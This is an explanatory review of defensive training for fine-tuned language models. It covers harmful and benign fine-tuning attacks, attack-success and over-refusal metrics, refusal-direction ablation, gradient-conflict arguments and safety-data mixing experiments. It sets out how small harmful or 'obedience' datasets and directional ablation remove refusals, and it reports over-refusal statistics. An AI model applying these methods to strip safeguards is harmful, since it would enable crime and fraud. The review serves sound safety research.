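# Defensive training for fine-tuned language models: safety supervision, adversarial data augmentation and their effects on internal representations

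## How fine-tuning weakens refusals and how the damage is measured

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Companies use it to make a general chat model answer in a house style, write a particular kind of code or handle medical questions. Most chat models have already gone through safety training, which teaches them to refuse requests for help with crime, weapons or fraud. Fine-tuning can undo part of this safety training, even when the new examples contain nothing harmful. Defensive training is any change to the training data or objective that aims to keep a model safe during or after fine-tuning.

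### Next-token training, refusals and LoRA

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers behind those probabilities, so that the token that really came next gets a higher one. The quantity that training lowers is the cross-entropy loss. For a prompt $x$ and a wanted answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, it is

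$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $y_{<t}$ for the part of the answer before token $t$. A probability of 0.5 on the right token adds 0.69 to the loss; a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. After each small batch of examples, the training algorithm works out how the loss responds to every weight and nudges the weights in the direction that lowers it.

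Refusal training can use the same loss. The developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, and usually adds reinforcement learning from human feedback, which bases the reward on people's preferences between answers. Much of the effect is on the first few tokens of the answer, where the model begins to refuse or comply.

Fine-tuning then applies the loss to the new examples. The loss has no term for refusals, so if the new data contain no harmful requests, it does not measure how the model responds to them. A weight change that improves contract summaries then lowers the loss even if it also makes refusals a little less likely.

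Full fine-tuning updates every weight. That is expensive for large models, and many developers use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, instead. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving each original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and training only a small correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, with the rank $r$ far smaller than either $d$ or $k$. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-16 correction to it has 131,072, less than one per cent as many. $B$ starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when fine-tuning begins. Hu and colleagues used this method to cut the memory needed to train GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Even such a small correction often weakens refusals.

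### The first demonstration, and what has held up

In the classic study, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, and tested them on 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the main measure was the share of answers that scored 5.

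Fine-tuning on ten harmful requests with harmful answers raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8% and cost less than 20 cents. Ten examples raised Llama-2's rate from 0.3% to 50.0%, and fifty raised it to 80.3%. The test instructions did not overlap with the training ones, so the models had evidently not just memorised the examples. Qi and colleagues also wrote ten examples that contained no toxic text but were designed to make the model prioritise obedience. After ten passes over these, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate rose from 0% to 87.3%. None of the moderation tools they tried had flagged the data.

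Ordinary data also did damage, though less. One pass over Alpaca, a public set of general instructions with answers, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 5.5% to 31.8% and Llama-2's from 0.3% to 16.1%. The starting figures differ from those above because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. Dolly, a similar dataset, had a somewhat smaller effect on both models. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally increased the damage. Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes but tested neither. The models may forget their earlier training, and there may be a built-in tension between being helpful and being harmless.

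Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakens refusals in newer models. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, used only harmless data to produce 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights. In 84 of the 138, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points. The LoRA runs took only 200 steps on 1,600 examples. One version of Ministral-8B complied with 91.7% of harmful requests, though the original model already complied with 24.3%.

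The damage depended heavily on the fine-tuning data. In the LoRA runs on the seven main models, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs, Dolly in 18 of 21 and Code-Alpaca, a set of programming instructions, in 15 of 21. Grade-school maths problems and medical exam questions mostly left refusals unchanged. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, where the maths problems raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points. Full fine-tuning did more harm than LoRA, although the two recipes also used different learning rates. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 53.5% to 84.4% of harmful requests after full fine-tuning and at most 59.0% after LoRA. Three runs that differed only in their random seed could end up to 26 points apart, so a defence tested on a single run may succeed by chance.

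Newer models are also still vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning data. *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) found that fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten synthetic harmful examples made it give more harmful answers.

### Who controls the training

These experiments blur together three situations that call for different defences.

Suppose a hospital's software team fine-tunes an open model to write discharge letters and wants it to keep refusing harmful requests. The team controls the data and the training, so it can add refusal examples, change the loss, test several versions and discard the bad ones. Its main difficulty is that it won't notice that the refusals have weakened if it checks only the letters.

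In a fine-tuning service, a customer uploads data and the provider trains the model on its own servers. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual assumptions: the customer controls only the dataset, while the provider chooses the algorithm and its settings and may filter the data or add to it. (OpenAI's service did let customers set the number of passes over the data when Qi and colleagues used it.) Some fraction $p$ of the upload may be harmful, by design or through carelessness, and benign fine-tuning is the case $p = 0$. The provider could repeat its whole safety training after each job, but Huang and colleagues note that this costs too much per customer and may make the model worse at the customer's task.

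Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone who downloads them controls all further training, including the data, the loss and the number of steps. Adding refusals to the fine-tuning data does not protect against someone who wants the refusals gone, because that person will leave them out. The developer can only act before release, by hardening the model so that later training does less damage or takes longer to do it. This is much harder than meeting the hospital's needs, and a method that fails at it completely can still work well for the hospital.

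### Two error rates

The standard measure of the damage is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers harmfully. With $H$ as the set of harmful requests and $J$ as a judge that returns 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{x \in H} J(x, \text{answer to } x)$$

which is, in slightly different notation, the definition in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026). The name comes from research on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into complying. In fine-tuning studies there is often no trick at all, just a plain harmful request. Qi and colleagues' "harmfulness rate" and Cao and colleagues' "harmful compliance" are close relatives of the same number. Lower is safer.

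Its counterpart is the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. A lower rate means the model is more useful.

A fall in a model's attack success rate, the share of harmful requests it answers, means little without its over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests it refuses. On a test with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, a model that refuses all 200 has an attack success rate of 0%, but its over-refusal rate is 100% and nobody would use it. A model that answers 5 of the harmful requests and refuses 3 of the harmless ones is much more useful, even though its attack success rate is higher, at 5%. Both rates matter for any defence that trains on refusals, because such training pushes a model some way towards refusing everything. Over-refusal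 can rise as much as attack success falls. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan (2026) found that mixing in safety examples put one model's attack success rate 51.1 points below its starting level and its over-refusal rate 53.4 points above.

Models that comply with fewer harmful requests do not necessarily refuse more harmless ones. *OR-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of harmless prompts that models are likely to refuse, reported a rank correlation of 0.89 between safety and over-refusal, meaning that safer models mostly refused more harmless prompts. But *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.032) across 21 models. One of them, Airavata, refused 40.70% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.70% of harmful ones. Neither rate can therefore be inferred from the other. Over-refusal rates also depend heavily on the prompts, because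 harmless requests that sound dangerous are refused far more often than everyday ones.

### How judges score answers, and how they go wrong

A study may need labels for many thousands of answers, so a program usually judges them. The crudest programs search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" and count every answer without one as compliance, so they can't distinguish a harmful answer from gibberish. Classifiers such as Meta's Llama Guard, a language model fine-tuned to label content as safe or unsafe, instead assess what the answer says. Other studies use a general chat model with a written rubric, as Qi and colleagues did with GPT-4. Cao and colleagues used two such judges to sort answers into refusal, deflection, compliance and incoherent text, and the two agreed on what counted as compliance for 98.7% of the answers from LoRA models.

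Agreement between automated judges doesn't guarantee accuracy. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with 6,642 human labels and found cases where the judges were nearly unanimous and wrong. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, one widely used judge was right as little as 45% of the time. Accuracy should be a good deal higher on the ordinary tests used in fine-tuning research, which contain many plain refusals. The human labellers saw only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so the sample contains many of the cases that judges get wrong, and most of the answers came from jailbreak attacks that distort a model's output. The result still gives reason to distrust small differences between methods.

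Fine-tuning can also break a model's output in ways that a safety classifier mistakes for harm. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained four small models on several harmless tasks, including multiple-choice science questions where the correct output is a single letter. Some of the resulting models then answered harmful requests with a single letter too, and Llama Guard marked many of those replies as unsafe. One Qwen model's measured harmfulness rose from 27.01% to 48.74% after this training, but much of that rise is probably due to broken output rather than lost safety.

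The choice of test questions could even reverse the result. After training on maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another. The Qwen model's harmfulness fell to 8.46% after the same training. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that benign fine-tuning can improve safety as well as degrade it. This conflicts less with Cao and colleagues' larger study than it seems to, because four of the five datasets Vishnubhotla and colleagues used were narrow tasks with checkable answers, which rarely weakened refusals in the larger study either. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from Vishnubhotla's group, found surprising swings in safety scores after seemingly trivial changes to the set-up.

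*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for comparing attack success rates: the rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, and each must be a valid measurement of its quantity. Published comparisons often fail the first condition. Suppose a model answers a harmful request 2% of the time. A study that sends the request once will record a success rate of about 2%, while a study that sends it fifty times and counts any success will record about 64% for the same model. Percentages from different papers are therefore a poor basis for ranking defences. Comparisons within one paper, with the same questions, judge and number of tries, are much more informative.

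### Activations and the refusal direction

Both error rates measure a model's outputs. To learn what fine-tuning changed inside the model, many researchers look at its activations. As a model processes a prompt, each layer computes an activation for each token, which is a vector of typically several thousand numbers. $x_i^{(l)}$ denotes the activation at token position $i$ and layer $l$. Later layers build on these vectors, and the last layer produces the probabilities for the next token.

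Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for refusal in these vectors with a very simple tool. They ran a model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations of each group and subtracted:

$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{p \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{p \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(p)$$

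They did this at every layer and at each formatting token between the end of the user's request and the start of the answer, which gave many candidate vectors. They chose as the refusal direction the candidate with the strongest effect on refusal and the least effect on everything else.

A difference between averages could be a by-product with no influence on behaviour. Directional ablation tests for influence by deleting the direction and watching what happens. With $\hat r$ as the refusal direction scaled to length 1, each activation $x$ becomes

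$$x' = x - \hat r \,(\hat r^{\top} x)$$

The term in brackets measures how far the activation $x$ extends along $\hat r$. The subtraction is a projection that removes this component and leaves the rest of $x$ unchanged. In two dimensions, with $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $x = (5, 0)$, the bracket equals 3 and $x' = (3.2, -2.4)$, which is at right angles to $\hat r$.

Arditi and colleagues applied the operation at all layers and positions in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. The models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but after the change they refused far fewer and produced unsafe answers. Adding the direction at a single layer made models refuse harmless requests. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous. This is strong evidence that the direction influences refusal, because the interventions could both reduce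 and induce refusals across several model families. The direction's control over refusal was less complete in some models than the paper's title suggests. On a separate benchmark, a permanent version of the same edit gave Llama-2 70B an attack success rate of 62.9% with no system prompt, but only 4.4% with its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines.

Other directions can also control refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent instead of averaging to search for directions that controlled refusal without changing answers to harmless requests. In every model they tested, they could build a cone of such directions, meaning all the combinations of a few basis directions with non-negative weights. The cones had up to five dimensions, though more of the directions sampled from the larger cones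 worked poorly.

Refusal directions at right angles to each other may still belong to one mechanism, because a model's layers are not linear. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that deleting one such direction in an early layer can weaken the other in later layers. They therefore set a stricter test, under which deleting either direction must leave the other's presence unchanged at every layer. Several directions passed and still affected refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, deleting more of them together produced more harmful answers, and deleting four or more had a larger effect than deleting the difference-in-means direction. However, the search used the same target answers throughout, which may have limited how distinct the mechanisms it found could be.

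Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. The directions were clearly different, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 would mean identical). Yet adding any of them had much the same effect, increasing refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. Deleting the safety direction, however, did not remove all of the non-safety refusals. A fine-tuned model could therefore lose much of its activation along one measured direction and still refuse through another.

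## Mathematical arguments about what defensive training can protect

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals because the task loss ignores them, and the obvious remedy is to add a term for them. Let $L_{\text{task}}$ be the loss on the new data and $L_{\text{safe}}$ the loss on a set of safety examples, harmful requests paired with refusals. The trainer then minimises

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \beta\, L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

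where $\beta \ge 0$ sets how much the refusals count. Mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data has much the same effect, with their share of the mix setting $\beta$. For a single small step, ordinary calculus shows what the extra term achieves. Claims about a whole training run need further assumptions, and some of those are doubtful.

### One training step

The gradient of a loss lists its slope with respect to every weight. Write $g_{\text{task}}$ and $g_{\text{safe}}$ for the gradients of the two losses. A step of size $\eta$ moves the weights by $-\eta(g_{\text{task}} + \beta g_{\text{safe}})$. For a small step, the change in the safety loss is roughly its gradient times this movement:

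$$\Delta L_{\text{safe}} \approx -\eta\left(g_{\text{task}}\cdot g_{\text{safe}} + \beta\,\|g_{\text{safe}}\|^2\right)$$

The $\beta$ term always pushes the safety loss down. The product $g_{\text{task}}\cdot g_{\text{safe}}$ can have either sign, and when it is negative, learning the task makes refusals less likely.

For example, a model with two weights might have the gradients $g_{\text{task}} = (1, -0.2)$ and $g_{\text{safe}} = (0, 1)$. Their dot product is −0.2 and the squared length of $g_{\text{safe}}$ is 1, so the safety loss changes by $-\eta(\beta - 0.2)$. With no safety term ($\beta = 0$), the loss rises by $0.2\eta$. It falls only if $\beta$ exceeds 0.2, and at $\beta = 0.5$ it falls by $0.3\eta$.

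The threshold for $\beta$ depends on how well the model already refuses. A model that refuses almost everything in the safety set has a small safety gradient, say $(0, 0.1)$. The product is then −0.02, the squared length is 0.01, and $\beta$ must exceed 2. With a smaller $\beta$, the safety loss rises at first, and its gradient grows until the safety term offsets the effect of the fine-tuning loss. A safety term therefore tends to limit the damage without preventing all of it.

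Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, measured the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It was 0.02 on benign data, so the gradients were almost at right angles. It fell to −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful and to −0.16 when all of it was. They also fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 examples of a sentiment task, some of them replaced by harmful ones, and mixed in 100 safety examples. When 5% of the task data was harmful, 3.1% of answers were unsafe, compared with 34.9% without the safety examples. When 25% was harmful, the figures were 37.5% with the safety examples and 53.8% without. This fits the formula, since a fixed amount of safety data does less as the conflict grows.

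The trainer can also correct for a negative product by subtracting from $g_{\text{task}}$ its component along $g_{\text{safe}}$. In the example above, this turns $(1, -0.2)$ into $(1, 0)$, so any positive $\beta$ lowers the safety loss. Yi and colleagues combined this projection with a penalty for departing from the original model's answers to harmful requests, and unsafe answers stayed at 4.2% when 25% of the data was harmful. *NeuronGuard* (2026) found a negative product in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps and uses a similar correction. Even gradients that are at right angles on average will conflict in many individual batches.

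Conflict between gradients does not explain all of the damage, though, and low conflict at the start of fine-tuning evidently doesn't guarantee safety by the end. *When Safety Routing Breaks* ranked examples from Alpaca by how closely their gradients resembled those of harmful training data, then fine-tuned three versions of Llama-3.1-8B on the 100 least similar. Attack success rates still reached 53% to 55%, compared with 63% to 83% for 100 random examples. With another ranking method, the low-conflict examples produced rates of 62% to 71% and did more damage than random ones to one version of the model.

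### Requests that the safety examples leave out

$L_{\text{safe}}$ is an average over particular requests, so minimising it does not guarantee safe answers to others. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) considers a model that has fully minimised the combined loss, and gives an upper bound on its shortfall on the requests the developer cares about. The bound is a sum of terms. One shrinks in proportion to $1/\beta$. The others measure how far the safety examples differ from the original safety data, in both requests and answers, and no choice of $\beta$ reduces them. If the examples cover weapons and fraud but not self-harm, giving them more weight does not guarantee safe answers about self-harm. The model may still generalise, since this is only an upper bound.

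The experiments on Llama-2-7B support the theorem only indirectly, because they used general instructions in place of safety data and measured loss rather than refusal rate. Still, when GPT-4 had written the original answers, substitute answers from GPT-4 preserved the trained behaviour better than an older model's answers to the same prompts.

Chen and colleagues also showed that the safety term worsens task performance by at most $\beta$ times the disagreement between the two datasets on prompts that appear in both, so it does no harm when they share no prompts. The bound assumes that the model can fit its answer to each prompt independently of the others. Real models use the same weights for every prompt, and over-refusal is one sign that training on some prompts changes the answers to others.

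A trainer can instead keep the weights within some distance $r$ of the original model's. If the safety loss changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, it can rise by at most $Kr$. This method needs no safety examples, but $K$ is hard to estimate for a real model, and in Chen and colleagues' experiments the restriction reduced task performance more than the safety term did.

### Curvature and the fourth-power law

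The one-step formula also leaves out curvature, the change in a loss's slope as the weights move. In the two-weight example with $\beta = 0.5$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the formula predicts that the safety loss falls by 0.03. If that loss has a curvature of 10 along the first weight, the curvature term adds $\tfrac12 \times 10 \times 0.1^2 = 0.05$, so the safety loss rises by 0.02.

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) use curvature to explain how fine-tuning on an unrelated task can damage a model's safety. Refusals seem to depend on a few directions among billions of weights. In a model with $n$ weights and $d$ sensitive directions, a random step has, on average, only $d/n$ of its squared length along those directions, which suggests that such fine-tuning should do almost no harm. Springer, Lee and colleagues propose that training can start at right angles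 to the sensitive directions and then bend into them.

The theory assumes that the starting model already answers safety-relevant prompts exactly as its developer wants. The safety loss is then at its minimum and $g_{\text{safe}} = 0$, so the one-step formula predicts no change at all. (An appendix offers a weaker assumption, but that also forces $g_{\text{safe}}$ to be zero.) Damage appears only at second order, as

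$$\Delta L_{\text{safe}} \approx \tfrac12\, \Delta\theta^{\top} F\, \Delta\theta$$

where $\Delta\theta$ is the total movement of the weights. $F$, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly the model's answers to those prompts respond to movement in each direction. The theory then requires three things: $F$ is large in only a few directions, the task gradient at first has almost no component along them, and the curvature of the task loss turns the path towards them with some strength $\gamma$.

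A toy case shows the mechanism. A model has two weights, $x$ and $y$, which both start at zero, and it is trained on the task loss $-x - xy$. Its safety loss is $50y^2$. At first the task loss slopes only along $x$, and moving along $x$ does not change the safety loss. As $x$ grows, the task loss also begins to slope along $y$. After a short time $t$, the weights have moved by about $t$ along $x$ and $t^2/2$ along $y$, so the safety loss is about $12.5\,t^4$, which is 0.00125 at $t = 0.1$ and 0.02 at $t = 0.2$.

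Springer and colleagues show that the same power holds in general. Early in training, the safety loss grows at least in proportion to $\gamma^2 t^4$, where $t$ is the step size times the number of steps. Doubling the learning rate therefore has the same effect as doubling the number of steps. Under this law, the damage is very small at first and then climbs steeply, growing 16-fold when $t$ doubles. The early damage is worse if the task gradient has a component along a sensitive direction from the start, because the loss then grows with $t^2$, which is larger than $t^4$ when $t$ is small.

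The proof has a gap because it subtracts an error term of order $t^3$, which can outweigh $t^4$ at short times. At $t = 0.1$, for example, $t^3$ is 0.001 and $t^4$ is 0.0001. The conclusion fails if the safety loss in the toy case is replaced with $50(y - x^2/2)^2$. This loss has the same curvature at the starting point and still meets the three conditions, but the floor of its safe valley bends the same way as the training path, so the loss grows only as $t^8$. An appendix to the paper handles sensitive directions that rotate during training by requiring the rotation to be weak compared with $\gamma$, but the experiments measure neither the rotation nor $\gamma$.

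A bigger limitation for defensive training is that the theorem describes training on the task loss alone. Adding a safety term changes the dynamics of the degradation that Springer and colleagues call "structurally inevitable". In the original toy case with $\beta = 1$, the safety term pulls $y$ back as soon as it leaves zero, and at $t = 0.2$ the safety loss is about a hundred times smaller than without the term. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) similarly found in experiments on general abilities that learning a new task need not cause forgetting if the loss includes past data, and that text generated by the model can stand in for those data. The theorem also does not cover methods that remove the sensitive component of the gradient at every step, which would hold $y$ at zero in the toy case. Such methods could still fail if the sensitive directions rotate, as Springer and colleagues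 argue separately from the theorem.

The paper's experiments tested parts of the theory on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, but not the fourth-power law. $F$ did have a few dominant directions. The paper also reports an overlap score, which measures how far a completed fine-tuning run had moved the weights along those directions. The score mostly separated benign datasets from damaging ones with full fine-tuning, but showed no clear relation to harmfulness with LoRA. Fine-tuning did not always cause damage. After LoRA training on dialogue summaries or maths problems, Llama's harmfulness score was 1.10 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.11 before.

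*When Safety Routing Breaks* offers independent but mixed evidence on the geometry. The strongest direction accounted for 49% of the measured curvature for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions, which supports the idea of a few sensitive directions. But extra safety training had reduced the curvature for refusals roughly a hundredfold across most layers, which fits poorly with a theory in which safety depends on sharply curved directions. Fine-tuning on 100 benign examples then raised the peak curvature in part of the last layer 11.2-fold, so a theory that uses $F$ computed at the starting point may become inaccurate early in fine-tuning.

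### Coverage of possible prompts

*The Evaluation Game* (Wang, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) models which prompts a round of refusal training affects, without considering the model's weights. In this game, an auditor looks for prompts that get past a model's refusals, and a trainer fixes the failures. Each prompt is a point in a space where distance measures dissimilarity. Training the model to refuse one prompt also makes it refuse every prompt within a radius $\varepsilon$. The model's coverage is the union of these neighbourhoods.

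In each round the auditor sends a batch of prompts, and the miss ratio is the share of the batch that falls outside the coverage. The trainer then adds the batch to the training data and fine-tunes again. Both sides make new prompts only by transforming old ones, for example by asking for the answer in French or as a tutorial. The trainer may be able to transform one prompt per round, apply one transformation to many prompts, or apply every transformation to every prompt. The auditor wins if the miss ratio stays above a chosen level for a set number of rounds.

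Wang and colleagues solve part of the game for a very simple space, a circle of circumference 1. The auditor moves in steps of $1/p$ and the trainer can shift prompts by multiples of $1/q$. With $p = 5$ and $q = 3$, the auditor visits 0, 1/5, 2/5, 3/5 and 4/5 in turn, while the trainer can shift any prompt by 1/3 or 2/3. Shifted prompts never land exactly on one of the auditor's other points. The closest they come is 1/15, for instance between 1/3 and 2/5. In general the critical distance is

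$$\varepsilon^\star = \frac{\gcd(p,q)}{pq}$$

The trainer's transformations are therefore useless when $\varepsilon$ is below 1/15. The trainer has to add the auditor's prompts one at a time, and the auditor gets five misses. With $\varepsilon = 0.08$, just above the threshold, the trainer can play as follows.

| Round | Auditor's prompt | Already covered? | Trainer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
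| 0 | 0 | No | Adds 0 |
| 1 | 1/5 | No | Adds 1/5, then shifts 0 and 1/5 by 2/3 to get 2/3 and 13/15 |
| 2 | 2/5 | No | Adds 2/5 |
| 3 | 3/5 | Yes | None needed |

The point 2/3 is 1/15 away from 3/5, and 13/15 is 1/15 away from 4/5, so both of the auditor's remaining prompts are covered. The auditor gets three misses instead of five. If $\varepsilon$ exceeds 2/15, shifting the first prompt by 1/3 and 2/3 covers the whole set.

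Small changes in the transformations can matter as much as the radius. If the auditor has six points instead of five, shifts by thirds land exactly on some of them, so a trainer who applies every shift covers all six after two rounds, however small $\varepsilon$ is. More generally, adversarial data augmentation helps only if the trainer's variations land near those an attacker will use. The exact thresholds apply only to the circle and to an auditor who moves around it in a predictable order.

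### A test of whether refusals generalise only locally

The coverage model depends on the assumption that refusal training works mainly near its training prompts. To test this, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B to refuse 47 jailbreak prompts. They used rank-1 LoRA and cycled through the prompts until each model had seen 1,600 examples. They then gave each model 2,999 other jailbreak prompts, ten times each, and used a larger model, OLMo-3.1-32B, to identify refusals. To measure distance, they condensed each prompt's activations in the original model into one vector, trying three methods, and found the nearest training prompt. The table gives the average refusal rates, and the refusal levels near and far from the training prompts for the distance measure with the strongest effect.

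| Model | Refusals before | Refusals after | After, near | After, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 30% | 81% | 100% | 22% |
| Mistral | 12% | 86% | 96% | 57% |
| Qwen | 29% | 74% | 87% | 26% |

The paper describes refusal as highly correlated with distance, but it supports this by comparing fitted curves and reports no correlation coefficients. Across the three models, two training set-ups per model and three distance measures, a curve that varied with distance always fitted better than a flat line. The advantage ranged from 6.7 to 9,046 on a scale where 2 counts as substantial. The weakest result was for Mistral, with distances based on average last-layer activations. Over-refusal hardly changed, and the models refused at most one of 30 harmless requests.

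Refusals therefore become rarer with distance, but without the sharp edge assumed in the mathematical model. Llama's fitted refusal rate declines gradually over more than 40% of the distance range. Training on 47 prompts also generalised substantially, raising the average refusal rate on prompts outside the training set by 45 to 74 percentage points. That average probably overstates the reach of the training, because Wang and colleagues deliberately filled the test set with near neighbours and drew only 384 of the 2,999 prompts at random. The curves also show refusal rates after fine-tuning, not the change from before, so part of the slope may arise because the original models were already less likely to refuse distant prompts.

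The assumption about transformations has less consistent support. Wang and colleagues could approximate most transformations by a rescaling and a shift in averages of early-layer activations, and undoing a transformation roughly reversed the shift. This did not hold in the final token's activations, and the fitted shifts for some transformations in Llama and Qwen pointed in the wrong direction.

### Predictions for the experiments

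According to the one-step formula, safety examples should protect well when the task data are benign, and a fixed number of them should protect less as the harmful share of the task data grows. This is the safest prediction because the formula holds for any smooth loss and small enough steps. Both gradients change during training, so the formula doesn't give the right number of safety examples.

Protection should also be weaker for harmful requests that differ from the safety examples. Chen and colleagues' theorem and the locality experiment both support this prediction, so it doesn't depend on the circle or on a fixed radius. It implies that varied examples should protect better than many similar ones, and that experiments on training with adversarial prompts should show smaller gains against unfamiliar attacks. Testing a defence only on requests like its training examples will therefore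 overstate how well it protects.

The coverage model also implies that extra safety examples never hurt, because adding a new neighbourhood cannot remove an old one. But when *DataRx* (2026) fine-tuned models on maths problems, a few safety examples from one dataset cut attack success sharply, and adding more sometimes raised it again. The paper suggests that the examples covered too few kinds of risk and the model overfitted to them. With another dataset, more examples made the models less safe. Training examples interfere with one another in ways that the coverage model leaves out.

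The fourth-power law is the most fragile prediction. It describes the safety loss early in training with no safety term, and that loss may not track the attack success rate. The attack success rate cannot keep multiplying by 16, because it cannot exceed 100%. A proper test would measure the safety loss at many points early in a run and estimate the power from those measurements.

None of these arguments implies much protection for released weights, because anyone who fine-tunes them can set $\beta$ to zero and ignore any limit on distance.

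## Experiments on adding safety examples to the fine-tuning data

The simplest form of defensive training adds refusals to the fine-tuning data. According to the one-step formula, this should work well when the task data are harmless and less well as the harmful share grows. Most experiments support this, but they also show that badly chosen safety examples can leave a model less safe than if it had been trained on none, a problem the formula doesn't cover.

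A trainer collects harmful requests, usually from a public dataset, and pairs each with a safe answer. People can write the answers, but more often another language model generates them and people check them. The trainer then shuffles the pairs into the task data at a chosen ratio and fine-tunes the model as usual, with the same loss on every example. A more careful recipe also adds harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing weeds, and pairs them with helpful answers. Without these, the model may learn to refuse anything that contains the word "kill".

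### The early result

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) started from 2,000 questions that paid workers had written to get harmful answers from a model. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote the questions as instructions and produced safe answers, mostly refusals, which the researchers reviewed by hand. They added between 100 and 2,000 of these instruction-answer pairs to 20,000 general instructions from Alpaca and trained LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B with LoRA.

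Fine-tuned without safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Automated harmfulness scores began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced them substantially. At 500, safety examples make up 2.4% of the data, or about three in each batch of 128. Scores on three question-answering benchmarks changed by less than one point, even with 2,000 safety examples.

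Adding safety examples also caused over-refusal. The model trained with 2,000 safety examples, 9% of its data, responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, a much harder test than everyday requests. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the training data held too few harmless prompts of this kind, but they did not test whether adding more would help. Ruellan's later results suggest that over-refusal is still a problem.

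The wording of the safety examples also mattered. Models trained on the original questions ("How do I...?") complied with harmful instructions ("Write a guide to...") more often than models trained on instructions. This fits the prediction that protection weakens as requests differ more from the safety examples, though here they differed only in grammar.

The LLaMA and Falcon models had no earlier safety training, so the experiment shows that a few hundred examples can teach refusals, but not that they can preserve refusals a model already has. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, used the same safety examples to test whether they can. They first trained a Llama-2-7B model to refuse, which lowered its rate of harmful answers to 3.33%, and then fine-tuned it on four datasets.

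| Fine-tuning data | Share of safety examples | Harmful answers without them | Harmful answers with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 3% | 29.67% | 2.67% |
| Alpaca | 3% | 32.33% | 21.67% |
| 100 harmful examples | 10% | 64.00% | 44.33% |
| 100 list-writing examples from Alpaca | 10% | 69.67% | 60.67% |

At the same 3% share, the safety examples prevented all of the damage from the summaries but little more than a third of that from Alpaca, so no single ratio is safe for every task, even among harmless ones. The 100 list-writing examples were also harmless, but Hsiung and colleagues had picked them from a tight cluster of similar prompts because such clusters are especially damaging.

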